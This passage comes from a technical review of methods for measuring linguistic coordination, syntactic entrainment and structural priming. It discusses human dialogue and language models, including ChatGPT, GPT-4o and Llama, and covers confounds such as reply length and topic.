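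The score is directional because it pairs each of the partner's turns with the reply that follows. The partner's score comes from pairing each of the model's replies with the partner's next turn. If the partner uses negation in 40% of turns, whatever the model has just written, the partner scores 0 and the model still scores 0.24. Presence and absence also count differently. A partner who writes only "What?" has used no article, but Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee don't consider a reply with articles a failure to adapt. A correlation would count it as a mismatch.

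They applied the score to about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts and found positive coordination for all nine classes of function words tested. To check whether topic explained this, they compared each turn with the other character's second reply after it, rather than the first. The score fell for every class, so part of the effect comes from replying directly to a turn. One scriptwriter often writes both characters' lines and cannot gain either character's approval by coordinating their language, so coordination can appear in text even when whoever produces it has no social motive.

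According to Doyle and colleagues, a good measure should separate influence from similarity that existed before the conversation, treat different features separately, allow comparisons between common and rare features, and work with little data. The coordination score handles existing similarity fairly well because it subtracts the speaker's usual rate, and researchers can compute it for one feature at a time. But it does badly with common features. For example, a model that negates in 90% of its replies anyway can't score above 0.10.

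The score also depends on how often the partner negates. In the example, the model negated in 60% of its replies to negated turns and in 20% of the others. If the partner negated in 80 turns instead of 40 and the model kept to the same percentages, the model's overall rate would rise to 0.52 and its score would fall to 0.08, a third of what it was. Doyle and colleagues avoid this by measuring the change in log-odds. The odds of a negation are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, after a negated turn and 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, after any other, so they are six times as high after a negated turn, however often the partner negates.

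When a conversation has few exchanges, one word can change the score substantially. Suppose there are five exchanges and the partner negates once. If the model's only negation comes in reply to that turn, it scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If it comes in any other reply, the score is −0.2. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee therefore dropped pairs of speakers when a relevant count was below 10. Doyle and colleagues keep such pairs but use a statistical model that pulls the pairs' estimates toward the dataset average. Their method suits a study of many users better than a test of one unusual persona.

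Doyle and colleagues simulated conversations between 500 pairs, averaging five exchanges each, with a known amount of adaptation. Their method recovered that amount about equally well for rare and common features, while the coordination score became less sensitive to it as features became more common. On real Twitter conversations, the two measures' results for 14 word classes correlated at only 0.40, so the choice of measure can change which features seem to converge most.

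Neither method controls for length. A long reply is more likely to contain almost any feature, and in human conversation long turns tend to get long replies. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, reanalysed US Supreme Court hearings with a related statistic, which measures how well a feature in one turn predicts the same feature in the reply. When they held reply length constant, the lawyers' coordination with the judges shrank by a factor of about five for articles and auxiliary verbs and nearly seven for impersonal pronouns. The judges' coordination with the lawyers practically disappeared in five of eight word classes. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, found that people's apparent tendency to align more with the powerful vanished or reversed when they controlled for features such as utterance length.

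### ChatGPT and its users in WildChat

Blevins used the coordination score to compare ChatGPT with its users in the WildChat logs. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese), with two to ten exchanges per conversation. Blevins counted function words with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts words into categories, and also tracked the 100 most frequent nouns in each language. In most languages a noun qualified only if it had a synonym in the lexical database WordNet, so that the speaker could have chosen another word.

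For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of English dialogue between people: DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations for language learners, and technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the English results. The last row, calculated from the published scores, leaves out negations.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Its users | DailyDialog | Ubuntu, asking for help | Ubuntu, giving help |
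|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Function words without negations | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

ChatGPT's average scores were higher than its users' in every language. For nouns, ChatGPT's averages ranged from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese, while users' stayed between 0.107 and 0.144. For function words, ChatGPT's ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, and users' from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. ChatGPT's high Italian average covers only five word classes, because the dictionary lacked the others, and one of the five, quantifiers, scored 0.337.

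Blevins concludes that people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as to one another, and that ChatGPT "overconverges" toward them. The first conclusion fits the English averages well, except for negation. Blevins suggests that once a system writes coherently enough, people adapt to it as usual, largely unconsciously.

The evidence for over-convergence on function words is mixed. With negations left out, ChatGPT's average coordination score is only slightly above DailyDialog's. Speakers in DailyDialog coordinated more than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. However, ChatGPT scored higher than the Ubuntu speakers on all nine classes of function words.

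The noun scores look far more dramatic, but topic could produce much of the gap between ChatGPT and its users. Gao and colleagues warn that pooling different conversations can create the appearance of coordination. Suppose half the exchanges in a sample are about programming, and users write "code" in 20% of their messages in that half. ChatGPT's replies are longer, so 80% of them contain the word, whether or not the user has just used it. In the other half, nobody uses it. Every user message with "code" comes from the programming half, so 80% of the replies to such messages contain the word, against 40% of all replies. ChatGPT therefore scores 0.80 minus 0.40, or 0.40, and the users score 0.20 minus 0.10, or 0.10. These scores are close to the real ones, although neither side in the example has responded to the other's choice of words.

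This problem arises only if the overall rates were pooled across conversations, which they probably were. Blevins averages the scores over all turns in the sample, and ten exchanges are far too few to estimate separate rates for 100 nouns. Blevins also reports no control for topic or reply length. The human comparisons don't help much, because people's turns are usually short and would get low scores for the same reason as the users' turns in the example.

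Users' requests also make repetition likely. The English nouns include "code", "function", "file", "error", "story" and "character". If someone asks why a function returns an error, a useful answer will probably contain both words, and a synonym listed in WordNet isn't necessarily a natural alternative. The Russian and Turkish lists had no synonym check, and the Turkish one includes the English words "the", "and" and "for". Requests may partly explain the negation score too, since if a user complains that a program does not run, the answer is likely to explain why it does not.

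The WildChat figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models, because the logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between model and user in 1,319 English conversations with the newer GPT-4o. Overlap between models was high in the reference games with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but those studies didn't use the coordination score or ordinary chat.

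A repeat of the study on newer logs could separate topic from adaptation by shuffling the model's replies within each conversation and recomputing the score, much as Gao and colleagues did with human dialogues. Any coordination that remains after shuffling comes from the conversation as a whole, and only the drop in the score is evidence of a response to the latest message. Comparing replies of similar length would control for verbosity. For nouns, it would also help to count only pairs of real alternatives, such as "reservation" and "booking", because a reply to a hotel room request can use either.

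## Measuring shared sentence structure in dialogue

Someone who hears "we gave them a toy" and answers "I showed him the jar" has copied the sentence's structure without reusing any of its words, so a measure of word overlap would miss it. To detect this kind of entrainment, researchers break sentences down into grammar rules and count how many recur. Baseline and reply length are problems here too, and length affects these counts enough to reverse a result.

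### From a sentence to a set of rules

The toy sentence comes from Reitter, Moore and Keller (2006), in *Priming of Syntactic Rules in Task-Oriented Dialogue and Spontaneous Conversation*. A program called a parser groups its words into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones, until it has a tree with the whole sentence at the top. Every point where the tree branches gives one rule:

- A sentence is a noun phrase ("we") plus a verb phrase ("gave them a toy").
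- A verb phrase is a verb ("gave") plus two noun phrases ("them" and "a toy").
- A noun phrase is an article ("a") plus a noun ("toy").

"I showed him the jar" has the same three rules. "We gave a toy to them" has all five words of the original but only two of the three rules, because its verb phrase consists of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase ("to them").

Researchers usually leave out rules with only one part, such as a noun phrase that is just a pronoun. They also leave out rules that occur only once in the collection, since nobody can have repeated them. The remaining rules can go into the same overlap formulas as words. This approach covers nearly every structure the speakers use, while controlled priming experiments test a few chosen structures.

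### Testing whether rules recur within a conversation

As with words, some rules recur by chance. To separate chance repetition from priming, Reitter and colleagues measured how quickly repetition fades. If hearing a rule makes a speaker more likely to use it, the rule should recur more often two seconds later than fifteen seconds later. It did when people followed a route on a map, but Reitter (2008) found in *Context Effects in Language Production* that repetition had fallen to the background rate after five or six seconds.

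A persona test usually concerns longer-lasting changes. To measure these, *Predicting Success in Dialogue* (Reitter and Moore, 2007) split each map dialogue in half and dropped ten seconds from the middle to exclude short-lived priming. It checked whether grammar rules used in the second half had also occurred in the first half of the same dialogue, then in the first half of a different dialogue, where no adaptation was possible. If the rules recur more often within the same dialogue, something about the shared conversation is responsible.

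Reitter and Moore found a strong effect of this kind, and it was stronger in pairs whose routes matched better. The short-lived effect had no such link with success. They developed the method further in *Alignment and task success in spoken dialogue* (2014), and Kandra and colleagues adapted it for language models. In their version, only rules from the other speaker's earlier turns count, so that a speaker who keeps repeating their own favourite structures doesn't appear to have adapted. Leaving out some interaction terms, the regression is:

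log-odds(rule occurs in the earlier part) = a + b × same conversation + c × ln(frequency) + d × ln(size)

"Same conversation" is 1 for the real partner and 0 for an unrelated speaker, so b is the amount the real partner adds to the log-odds. "Frequency" is how common the rule is in the whole collection, and "size" is the number of different rules in the earlier part.

The model has to include frequency because some rules occur in almost any conversation. If the rules sampled for the real partners were slightly more common, they would turn up more often even without adaptation. The model also has to include size because a longer or more varied text is more likely to contain any given rule. For example, a rule that makes up 1% of all rule uses has a 39% chance of occurring at least once among 50 uses and an 87% chance among 200. If the real museum visitor writes "ok cool" and the unrelated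 visitor writes long paragraphs, the guide will seem to share more structure with the unrelated visitor.

A rule's frequency and the size of the earlier part both affect the odds of finding the rule much more than being in the same conversation does. In the GPT-4o conversations that Kandra and colleagues analysed, doubling a typical rule's frequency multiplied the odds by about 2.4, and doubling the size of the earlier part multiplied them by about 2.3. Being in the same conversation multiplied them by only 1.22.

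### GPT-4o in seventeen styles

Kandra and colleagues created 17 GPT-4o agents with the same instructions except for a short description of how to write. One agent was "hesitant and unsure" and used fragmented sentences, and another was poetic and used complex sentences full of imagery. Each pair of agents discussed what makes a day good, which gave 136 conversations. Twelve of these got stuck in repeating patterns, leaving 124.

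The first 49% of each conversation served as the prime and the last 49% as the target. The researchers excluded passages that repeated a structure with identical words. The same-conversation coefficient b was 0.198, so the odds of finding a rule in the real partner's earlier turns were about 22% higher than in an unrelated speaker's. The same analysis of 650 human telephone calls from the Switchboard collection gave 0.228, or about 26%.

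The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, since the standard error for GPT-4o implies a range of roughly 0.09 to 0.31. But the similarity may be partly a coincidence. All the GPT-4o conversations were on the same topic, so even the unrelated speakers were discussing the same thing. The telephone calls covered various topics, which may explain some of the human effect. Human annotators also checked the sentence structures in the telephone calls, whereas only a parser analysed those in the GPT-4o conversations.

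The regression only records whether a rule occurred, not how often. If the guide's partner uses a common rule constantly and the guide starts to do the same, nothing changes, because the rule was already present on both sides. Kandra and colleagues therefore also compared how large a share of each speaker's rule uses went to each rule, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P(r) and Q(r) are the two speakers' shares for rule r, and M(r) is the average of the two, then:

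JSD = ½ × Σ P(r) log₂[P(r)/M(r)] + ½ × Σ Q(r) log₂[Q(r)/M(r)]

The sums run over all rules. The result is 0 when both speakers use every rule equally often and 1 when they have no rules in common. Suppose there are only two rules. One speaker uses them 80% and 20% of the time and the other 40% and 60%, which gives a divergence of 0.12. If they move to 70/30 and 50/50, it falls to 0.03, although neither has adopted a new rule or dropped an old one. (With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.69 instead of 1, and some software returns the square root, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

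This measure needs a lot of text, because most rules are rare. Kandra and colleagues had two of their agents, one "smooth and reassuring" and one "analytical and precise", hold 520 conversations, of which they kept 506. They pooled the rules from all the conversations for each successive 200-word section. The divergence fell throughout, gradually but fastest at the start. Pooling makes the estimates reliable, but the result doesn't show whether the agents converged a little in most conversations or a lot in some. It also comes from only one pair of styles.

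### How a longer reply can reverse the result

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined models' replies to people, rather than GPT-4o talking to itself. The paper used 707 conversations from material for English learners, in which Blevins and colleagues had replaced one speaker's turns with a model's. It covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, for a total of sixteen.

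Every model replied at the same 1,901 positions. For each rule in the preceding human turn, Eberstadt recorded whether the model's reply and the original human reply each contained it. As a baseline, Eberstadt also checked the model's reply for the rules in a random human turn from another conversation.

All sixteen models reused more rules from the real turn than from the random one. The comparison between instruction-tuned and pretrained models is less straightforward. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the instruction-tuned versions had a higher figure.

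| What is compared | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the partner's turn | 0.447 | 1.56 |
| Overlap with an unrelated turn | 0.743 | 2.10 |
| Partner-specific increment | −0.310 | 0.73 |
| Conditional reuse | −0.505 | 0.60 |

Instruction-tuned models shared more structure than pretrained models did, both with their partner's real turn and with a random one. But having the real turn instead of a random one multiplied the odds of reuse by about 2.4 in instruction-tuned models, compared with about 3.2 in pretrained models.

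This is mostly because instruction-tuned replies contain more grammar rules. Suppose the partner's turn has 4 rules. A short reply with 3 rules reuses 2 of them, and a long reply with 15 rules reuses 3. The long reply has the higher overlap because it covers 75% of the partner's rules, compared with 50% for the short one. But only one fifth of the long reply's rules come from the partner, compared with two thirds of the short reply's.

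We can then compare both replies with an unrelated turn that also has 4 rules. The long reply might contain 2 of them just because it has so many rules, while the short reply contains none. The increment is 25 percentage points for the long reply (75% minus 50%) and 50 points for the short one (50% minus 0%).

Conditional reuse accounts for reply length by comparing replies that contain the same number of different rules. If a model reuses 3 of its partner's 4 rules in a reply with 15 different rules, but other models typically reuse all 4 in replies of that size, the model has lower conditional reuse than they do. To estimate conditional reuse, Eberstadt added the number of different rules in the reply to the regression. The odds of reuse for instruction-tuned models then went from 56% higher than for pretrained models to 40% lower.

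Such an adjustment is less reliable when one group's replies are mostly long and the other's mostly short, because few replies are similar in length. Eberstadt therefore repeated the analysis using only reply lengths that were common in both versions of a model. The coefficient was still −0.423, though this range covered only a third of the replies from the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model. The reversal also doesn't show what instruction-tuned models would do if told to be brief. A model determines the length of its own replies, and one told to keep them short may also use different sentence structures.

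The adjustment changes the comparison with people in the same way. Before it, every instruction-tuned model reused more of the partner's rules than the person it replaced, while the pretrained models were close to the human level. After the adjustment, all eight pretrained models were above the human level, with odds of reuse about 2 to 2.5 times as high. Five instruction-tuned models were still above it, but by a smaller margin, and three Gemma models were indistinguishable from people.

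Blevins and colleagues found on other measures that pretrained models generally adapted more. Total overlap suggests the opposite, but the partner-specific increment and conditional reuse both match their finding, which largely resolves the apparent conflict. For a persona test, total overlap is the weakest of the three measures, because it would rise if the museum guide simply became more talkative.

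Eberstadt also searches in the opposite direction from Kandra and colleagues. Eberstadt starts from the rules in the partner's text and looks for them in the reply, which resembles recall for words. Kandra and colleagues start from the rules in the later text and look for them in the partner's earlier text, which resembles precision. Longer texts contain more matches, so a study that starts from the partner's rules has to control for the length of the reply, and one that starts from the reply has to control for the length of the partner's text.

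### Parser errors, topic and shared words

These measurements depend on the parser's trees being right, but Eberstadt did not check the parser's accuracy on conversational or model-written text. The human dialogues contained 10,887 different rules, but only 1,405 had more than one part and occurred more than once. Some of the rest are probably real but rare, and others are probably parsing mistakes.

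Random parsing mistakes tend to hide shared structure, because the same construction gets different trees in two places, but systematic mistakes can make structure look shared when it isn't. The museum visitor's "ok cool, whats the big jar for" has no apostrophe, capital letter or question mark, and a parser may misread it. If the guide also stops punctuating, the parser may misread the guide's replies in the same way, and a shared punctuation habit may be counted as shared syntax. A researcher can test for this by restoring standard spelling and punctuation in a copy of the dialogue and parsing it again. It also helps to check a sample of trees by hand, including those for any replies that a length limit cut short.

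The effect of topic is harder to remove, because particular words tend to occur in particular structures. The verb "give", for example, usually needs a giver, a thing given and a recipient. Two people discussing presents will both produce such sentences, whether or not either has adapted to the other. Reitter and colleagues excluded cases where a speaker repeated a whole phrase word for word, such as "outside of the monument". Kandra and colleagues did the same and also kept the topic constant. Neither excluding repeated phrases nor keeping the topic constant removes the effect of both speakers using the same verb with different words around it.

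Eberstadt did not match the random turns on topic, so the partner-specific increment includes the effect of topic. This seems to matter, because every model's reply was also closer to the partner's turn in vocabulary, by TF-IDF cosine, than the human reply was. Some of the extra shared structure probably came with the extra shared words.

In all sixteen models, the increment was also larger for rarer rules. Priming in people is strongest for rare structures too, so something similar could be happening in models. But Eberstadt notes that rare rules may also be tied to particular topics or phrases. Kandra and colleagues saw the same pattern and suspected that their yes-or-no coding caused it, since a common rule would turn up in the unrelated conversation anyway.

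Pseudo-dyads would help separate the effect of shared structure from that of shared vocabulary, as would adding the number of shared words to the regression. The most direct control is to rewrite the partner's turn in a different structure with nearly the same words, for instance by changing "we gave them a toy" to "we gave a toy to them". If the model's structures change accordingly, vocabulary can't explain the change.

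### Do people repeat each other's sentence structure?

Researchers disagree about whether people adopt each other's sentence structure at all in ordinary conversation. This makes a model's score harder to judge, because there is no agreed human level to compare it with.

Healey and colleagues found the opposite in two collections of everyday British conversation, one with 6,616 turns parsed by hand and one with 95,169 parsed by software. They compared each turn with the other speakers' five preceding turns and with their random-turn baseline. Their statistical model accounted for how many words each pair of turns shared. On their 0-to-1 scale, people's similarity in structure to the turn just before was 0.024 below chance in the first collection and 0.011 below chance in the second. Similarity rose to about chance for turns further back.

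Healey and colleagues argue that a conversation can't move forward if people keep producing the same kind of sentence. Speakers reuse each other's words, but for different purposes. For example, when someone mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, the other person replies, "Oh bugger Eileen!" They think priming still exists, but that the need to respond usefully overwhelms it.

The adjustment for shared words may account for part of this result. Random turns mostly share function words such as "of" and "the", which are closely tied to particular structures. Real neighbouring turns also share names and other topic words, which fit into almost any structure. The same number of shared words would then predict more shared structure for random turns than for real ones, so real conversation could fall below chance even if nobody was avoiding repetition. The effects are small enough for this to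 matter. Without the adjustment, though, speakers would appear to show syntactic entrainment whenever they stayed on topic.

Other results also depend on the method. In 2006, Reitter and colleagues found that people in the map task repeated each other's structures, while callers in Switchboard seemed, if anything, to avoid doing so. Two years later, Reitter analysed the same calls with a revised method that accounted for how often each syntactic rule occurs, and found that callers did repeat each other's structures.

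Some of the disagreement may come from different timescales. Healey and colleagues looked at the next few turns, whereas the positive Switchboard result from Kandra and colleagues concerns the two halves of a call. A person can answer a question with a sentence structured very differently from it and still come to use structures similar to their partner's over ten minutes.

Researchers have also compared how complex speakers' sentences are, rather than which grammatical rules they use. Xu and Reitter (2016) found that speakers' sentences become more similar in complexity, including in the larger of the two British collections in which Healey and colleagues found divergence. These findings are compatible because two speakers can use equally complex sentences built from different rules.

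*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five collections of human dialogue and to chatbot logs. The researchers measured complexity in four ways, including the depth of the parse tree and the distance between grammatically related words. They checked whether the speakers in each dialogue were closer in complexity at the end than at the start, then compared the share of dialogues where this happened with the share after shuffling the turns.

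They report convergence in four of the five human collections, but the standard was lenient. A collection had to show convergence on only one of four measures, at a significance threshold of 0.1. If the measures were independent, a collection without any convergence would pass about a third of the time. The evidence is strong for people explaining a board game, reasonably good for Japanese conversations on set topics, and weak elsewhere.

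In 7,850 English chatbot dialogues, none of the four measures showed convergence, and the shares were slightly below those for shuffled turns. In a further analysis of the four measures together, the two sides did grow more alike, though it's hard to say what a reader would notice in the text. A model may therefore reuse a terse user's grammar rules while still writing much more complex sentences.

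Researchers also disagree about whether syntactic entrainment in people depends on the partner. In *Repeat after us* (2019), Ostrand and Ferreira conclude that it doesn't. Their conclusion is compatible with a positive partner-specific increment, which shows only that a speaker's structures resemble those in the current conversation more than those in another. To test whether a speaker adapts to each partner separately, a researcher would need at least two partners with different habits in the same setting. For example, a model acting as a museum guide could talk to a formal and a casual visitor in one group chat. If it used the same mixture of their structures with both, it would have adapted to the text in its context but not to either visitor in particular.

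The dispute also affects comparisons between a model and the person it replaces. If people avoid repeating the previous sentence's structure, a model could exceed the human level without exceeding chance, so a study needs both baselines. Eberstadt compared the models with both baselines but did not compare the human replies with unrelated turns. The study therefore shows that the models reuse more of the partner's rules than chance predicts, and that many reuse more than people do in replies of the same size. It does not show whether the people in these dialogues entrained at all.

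## Structural priming experiments on language models

Shared structure is hard to separate from shared vocabulary in recorded dialogues. Psychologists avoid this problem by writing the sentences themselves. They write two versions of a sentence with the same meaning but different structures, then test whether each version makes its own structure more likely in the next sentence. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models.

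Most of these experiments use the dative alternation, the choice between the double-object form ("gave the man the book") and the prepositional form ("gave the book to the man"). A prepositional prime should make a prepositional target more likely.

### Priming as a change in probability

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure priming without having the model write anything. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, define the effect for one target sentence as:

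priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | alternative prime)

The two primes have the same content but different structures. The probability of the target is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each depending on the prime and on the target's earlier tokens. These products are tiny, around 10⁻¹⁸ for the sentences in this study, so the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Splitting the prime and target into tokens together is safest, because the split can depend on the preceding text. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) does this for 24 public models.

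*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with invented probabilities, which are much larger than real ones. The prime is "The cowboy shows an apple to the pirate" or "The cowboy shows the pirate an apple". The target is "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" or "The chef gives the swimmer a hat".

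| Prime | Prepositional target | Double-object target |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Double-object | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With natural logarithms, the priming effect is ln 0.04 − ln 0.03, or 0.29, for the prepositional target and ln 0.02 − ln 0.01, or 0.69, for the double-object target. A matching prime makes the prepositional target a third more probable and the double-object target twice as probable. The prepositional target is more probable than the double-object target after either prime, but this doesn't affect the result, because each effect compares the same target after the two primes.

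Michaelov and colleagues use a different measure, the prepositional target's share of the two targets' combined probability. This share is 0.04/0.05, or 80%, after the prepositional prime and 0.03/0.05, or 60%, after the double-object prime.

The two measures can appear to conflict. Suppose the probabilities in the top row were 0.04 and 0.03, and those in the bottom row 0.01 and 0.02. The prepositional share would still be higher after the prepositional prime (57% against 33%), but the double-object target would have a priming effect of −0.41, because it would be less probable after its own structure than after the other. Here the prepositional prime makes both targets more probable, perhaps for reasons unrelated to structure. Taking shares cancels out anything that changes both probabilities by the same factor. The two priming effects always add up to the change in the log-odds of one target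 against the other, which is 0.98 in both examples. A study should therefore report the effect for each structure, since a single positive effect may only reflect a prime that makes both targets more probable. Sinclair and colleagues call a positive effect for one structure and a negative one for the other "biased priming", and do not count it as evidence of structural priming.

### Early experiments with GPT-2

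Sinclair and colleagues built a corpus of about 1.3 million prime–target pairs by filling sentence templates with common nouns and verbs. It covers the dative alternation and the choice between active and passive. In the core part, with 15,000 pairs for each structure, prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and none of their nouns or verbs are closely associated. They also use different articles and, in the datives, different prepositions. For example, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" is the prime for "The professor sent the tea to the band".

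Most of the eleven models tested, all small by current standards, showed some priming. Only the two largest versions of GPT-2 had positive effects for all four structures. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime than after the alternative prime in 60.5% of pairs for actives, 65.4% for prepositional datives, 72.1% for double-object datives and 81.0% for passives. Without priming, one would expect about 50%.

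Repeating the verb made priming stronger in GPT-2 Large. Psychologists call this the lexical boost, and it also appeared among the people in the cowboy experiment. But for actives and double-object datives, repeating the articles and other function words strengthened priming more than repeating the verb did. In people, priming does not seem to depend on repeated function words.

Implausible primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", also weakened priming more in the model than in people, who still show priming after such sentences. In the model, the effect disappeared or turned negative for actives and prepositional datives and shrank for the other two structures.

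Two further tests are closer to a real conversation. In the first, short filler sentences such as "you might come" separated the prime from the target, which weakened the priming effect. With three fillers, the effect dropped drastically for datives but stayed fairly high for actives and passives. In the second, priming grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. However, the matching primes were always compared with a single alternative prime, so part of the growth may come simply from having more text of the same kind.

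### Other languages and larger models

Michaelov and colleagues ruled out most word repetition by putting the prime and target in different languages. They used seven multilingual models, with 564 million to 13 billion parameters, to repeat eight such experiments from research on bilingual people and four within a single language. Dutch and English primed each other in nearly every model. The effect between German and English was significant in only one model in one direction and two in the other. Greek primes affected English targets in all five models trained on Greek and in neither of the other two, as one would expect if priming depends on knowing the grammar.

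Every model showed structural priming in every experiment within a single language, including from Greek to Greek in the two models not trained on Greek. Repeated word forms may therefore account for some of the within-language effect. The evidence for abstract structure is better across languages, though it depends on the language pair. Michaelov and colleagues compared the direction of the effects with the human results, but not their size.

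Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, tested priming of English datives in GPT-2 Large and several models of about 7 billion parameters, including chat-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Priming was heavily skewed towards the double-object form, and more so in the newer models. Only 26–38% of sentences showed positive effects for both structures, and a stronger effect for one structure tended to go with a weaker effect for the other.

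Part of this pattern comes from the formula. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the". If a prepositional prime makes those four words more probable, it raises the priming effect for the first sentence and lowers it for the second by the same amount, even though the words fit either structure. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also summed the token effects from the first differing word onward. In the chat version of Llama 2, this weakened the correlation between the two effects from −0.76 to −0.52. Other studies that use the formula on datives would benefit from the same change.

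The probabilities of single tokens also show where the lexical boost comes from. When the prime and target shared nouns, only the repeated nouns became more probable, which is word repetition rather than structural priming. When they shared a verb, the nouns after it also became more probable even though they weren't in the prime, which looks more like an expectation about structure. A repeated preposition had a large effect too. A sentence-level score can therefore mostly measure word repetition when the prime and target share words.

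Jumelet and colleagues also found the inverse frequency effect, well known in people, in which rarer or less expected primes have a stronger effect. Priming was stronger when the models assigned the prime a low probability. It was also stronger when the prime's verb appeared in its less usual form, such as the prepositional form for a verb that usually takes the double-object form. Shared words were still the strongest predictor. Together, the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation.

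### Counting the structures a model writes

A change in probability does not show how often a model will write a structure. If the probability of a target sentence doubles from 10⁻¹⁸, the model will still almost never produce it. The formula also requires token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their chat models. Researchers can instead let the model write freely and count the structures it uses, as psychologists do with people.

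Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested structural priming in early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and in Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. In a simulated chat, a script asked the model to complete two sentences in turn. The start of the first sentence invited one of two structures. "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic ..." invites a double object, while "The racing driver gave the torn overall ..." invites a phrase like "to his mechanic". The second sentence, such as "The patient showed ...", allowed both. They ran each of the 32 sentence pairs 1,000 times.

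After completing the first sentence in the prepositional form, ChatGPT used that form for 71% of second sentences, compared with 58% after a double-object first sentence. For Vicuna the figures were 81% and 51%. Priming was stronger in both models when the two sentences had the same verb, an effect known as the lexical boost.

These percentages exclude pairs in which either completion was not a dative, about a fifth of the data, so they describe the choice between two forms, not how common either is. The experiment shows that a chat model's sentence structures depend on the preceding text, but the model wrote part of that text itself, by completing the first sentence. Because the analysis grouped pairs by what the model had written, a general preference for one form within a session could also have contributed to the difference.

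### Seven base models and four kinds of context

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, ran a larger test without giving the model part of the prime to write. They used seven base models, which are pretrained only: Phi-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, two of EuroLLM and two of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model completed a sentence that began with a dative verb, such as "The student sent the ...", in one of four conditions:

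- In the no-context condition, nothing came before it.
- In the non-dative condition, it followed a sentence such as "Roger is lucky."
- In the unrelated condition, it followed a dative sentence with no words in common and little similarity in meaning.
- In the coherent condition, it followed a dative sentence and reused the last person mentioned. For example, after a sentence about giving a toy to a man, it began "The man sent the ..."

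The table shows how often the models completed the sentence in each form, averaged over the seven models' published rates. It splits the unrelated condition by whether the prime had the same structure as the completion.

| Context | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Non-dative sentence | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated dative in the other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
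| Unrelated dative in the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Coherent dative in the same form | 33.3% | 21.2% |

An unrelated prime in the matching form added 18.1 percentage points for the prepositional form and 6.3 for the double object, compared with no context. But more than half of the prepositional gain also appeared after a double-object prime, so any sentence about giving something to someone seems to make the models more likely to write another one, in either form. A prime in the other form is therefore a better baseline than no context. The gain over that baseline was 7.4 points for the prepositional form and 4.7 for the double object, and it was positive and statistically significant for both forms in all seven models.

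The prepositional rate rose more in absolute terms, but the double-object rate rose more in relative terms. It more than doubled, while the prepositional rate rose by 37%. Pucci and colleagues connect the larger relative gain to the inverse frequency effect, since the double object is the rarer form in these models' output. However, a large relative gain is easier from a low starting rate, so a study should report both absolute and relative gains.

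If we leave out the non-dative completions, as Cai and colleagues did, the prepositional form makes up about 86% of datives after a prepositional prime and 69% after a double-object prime. This gap of roughly 18 points is between the gaps for ChatGPT and Vicuna, even though the materials and models were very different.

Coherence added another 6.1 points for the prepositional form and 12.2 for the double object, although the prepositional gain was not significant in the larger Gemma model. This comparison keeps the prime's structure the same, so it doesn't show whether coherence strengthens that structure in particular or datives in general. The coherent sentences also repeat a noun from the prime, which could produce a lexical boost.

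#### How reliable the labels are

A classifier built on the language model BERT labelled the completions as prepositional, double-object or non-dative. To check it, Pucci and colleagues labelled 2,700 completions from three of the seven models by hand. The classifier was right 86–90% of the time, but this figure overstates how well it identified datives, because most completions were non-dative and easy to recognise. Only 50–72% of its prepositional labels were correct. Its double-object labels were correct in 83–94% of cases, but it missed 35–42% of the real double objects.

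If the classifier makes such mistakes equally often in every condition, they mostly make the differences between conditions look smaller. They could create a false difference if the classifier reacted to something else that changes with the prime, such as repeated words.

The hand-labelled completions avoid this problem but give much weaker evidence. Compared with no context, unrelated prepositional primes raised prepositional completions from 6% to 15%, from 11% to 19% and from 6% to 22% in the three models. Only the last increase was statistically significant. Unrelated double-object primes raised double-object completions by just one or two points. Coherent primes raised them by 10 to 14 points over unrelated ones, significantly in two models. With only 100 completions per cell, the test could easily miss a real effect of a few points. The evidence that unrelated sentences prime double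 objects therefore depends heavily on the classifier.

#### Added repetition of words and meaning

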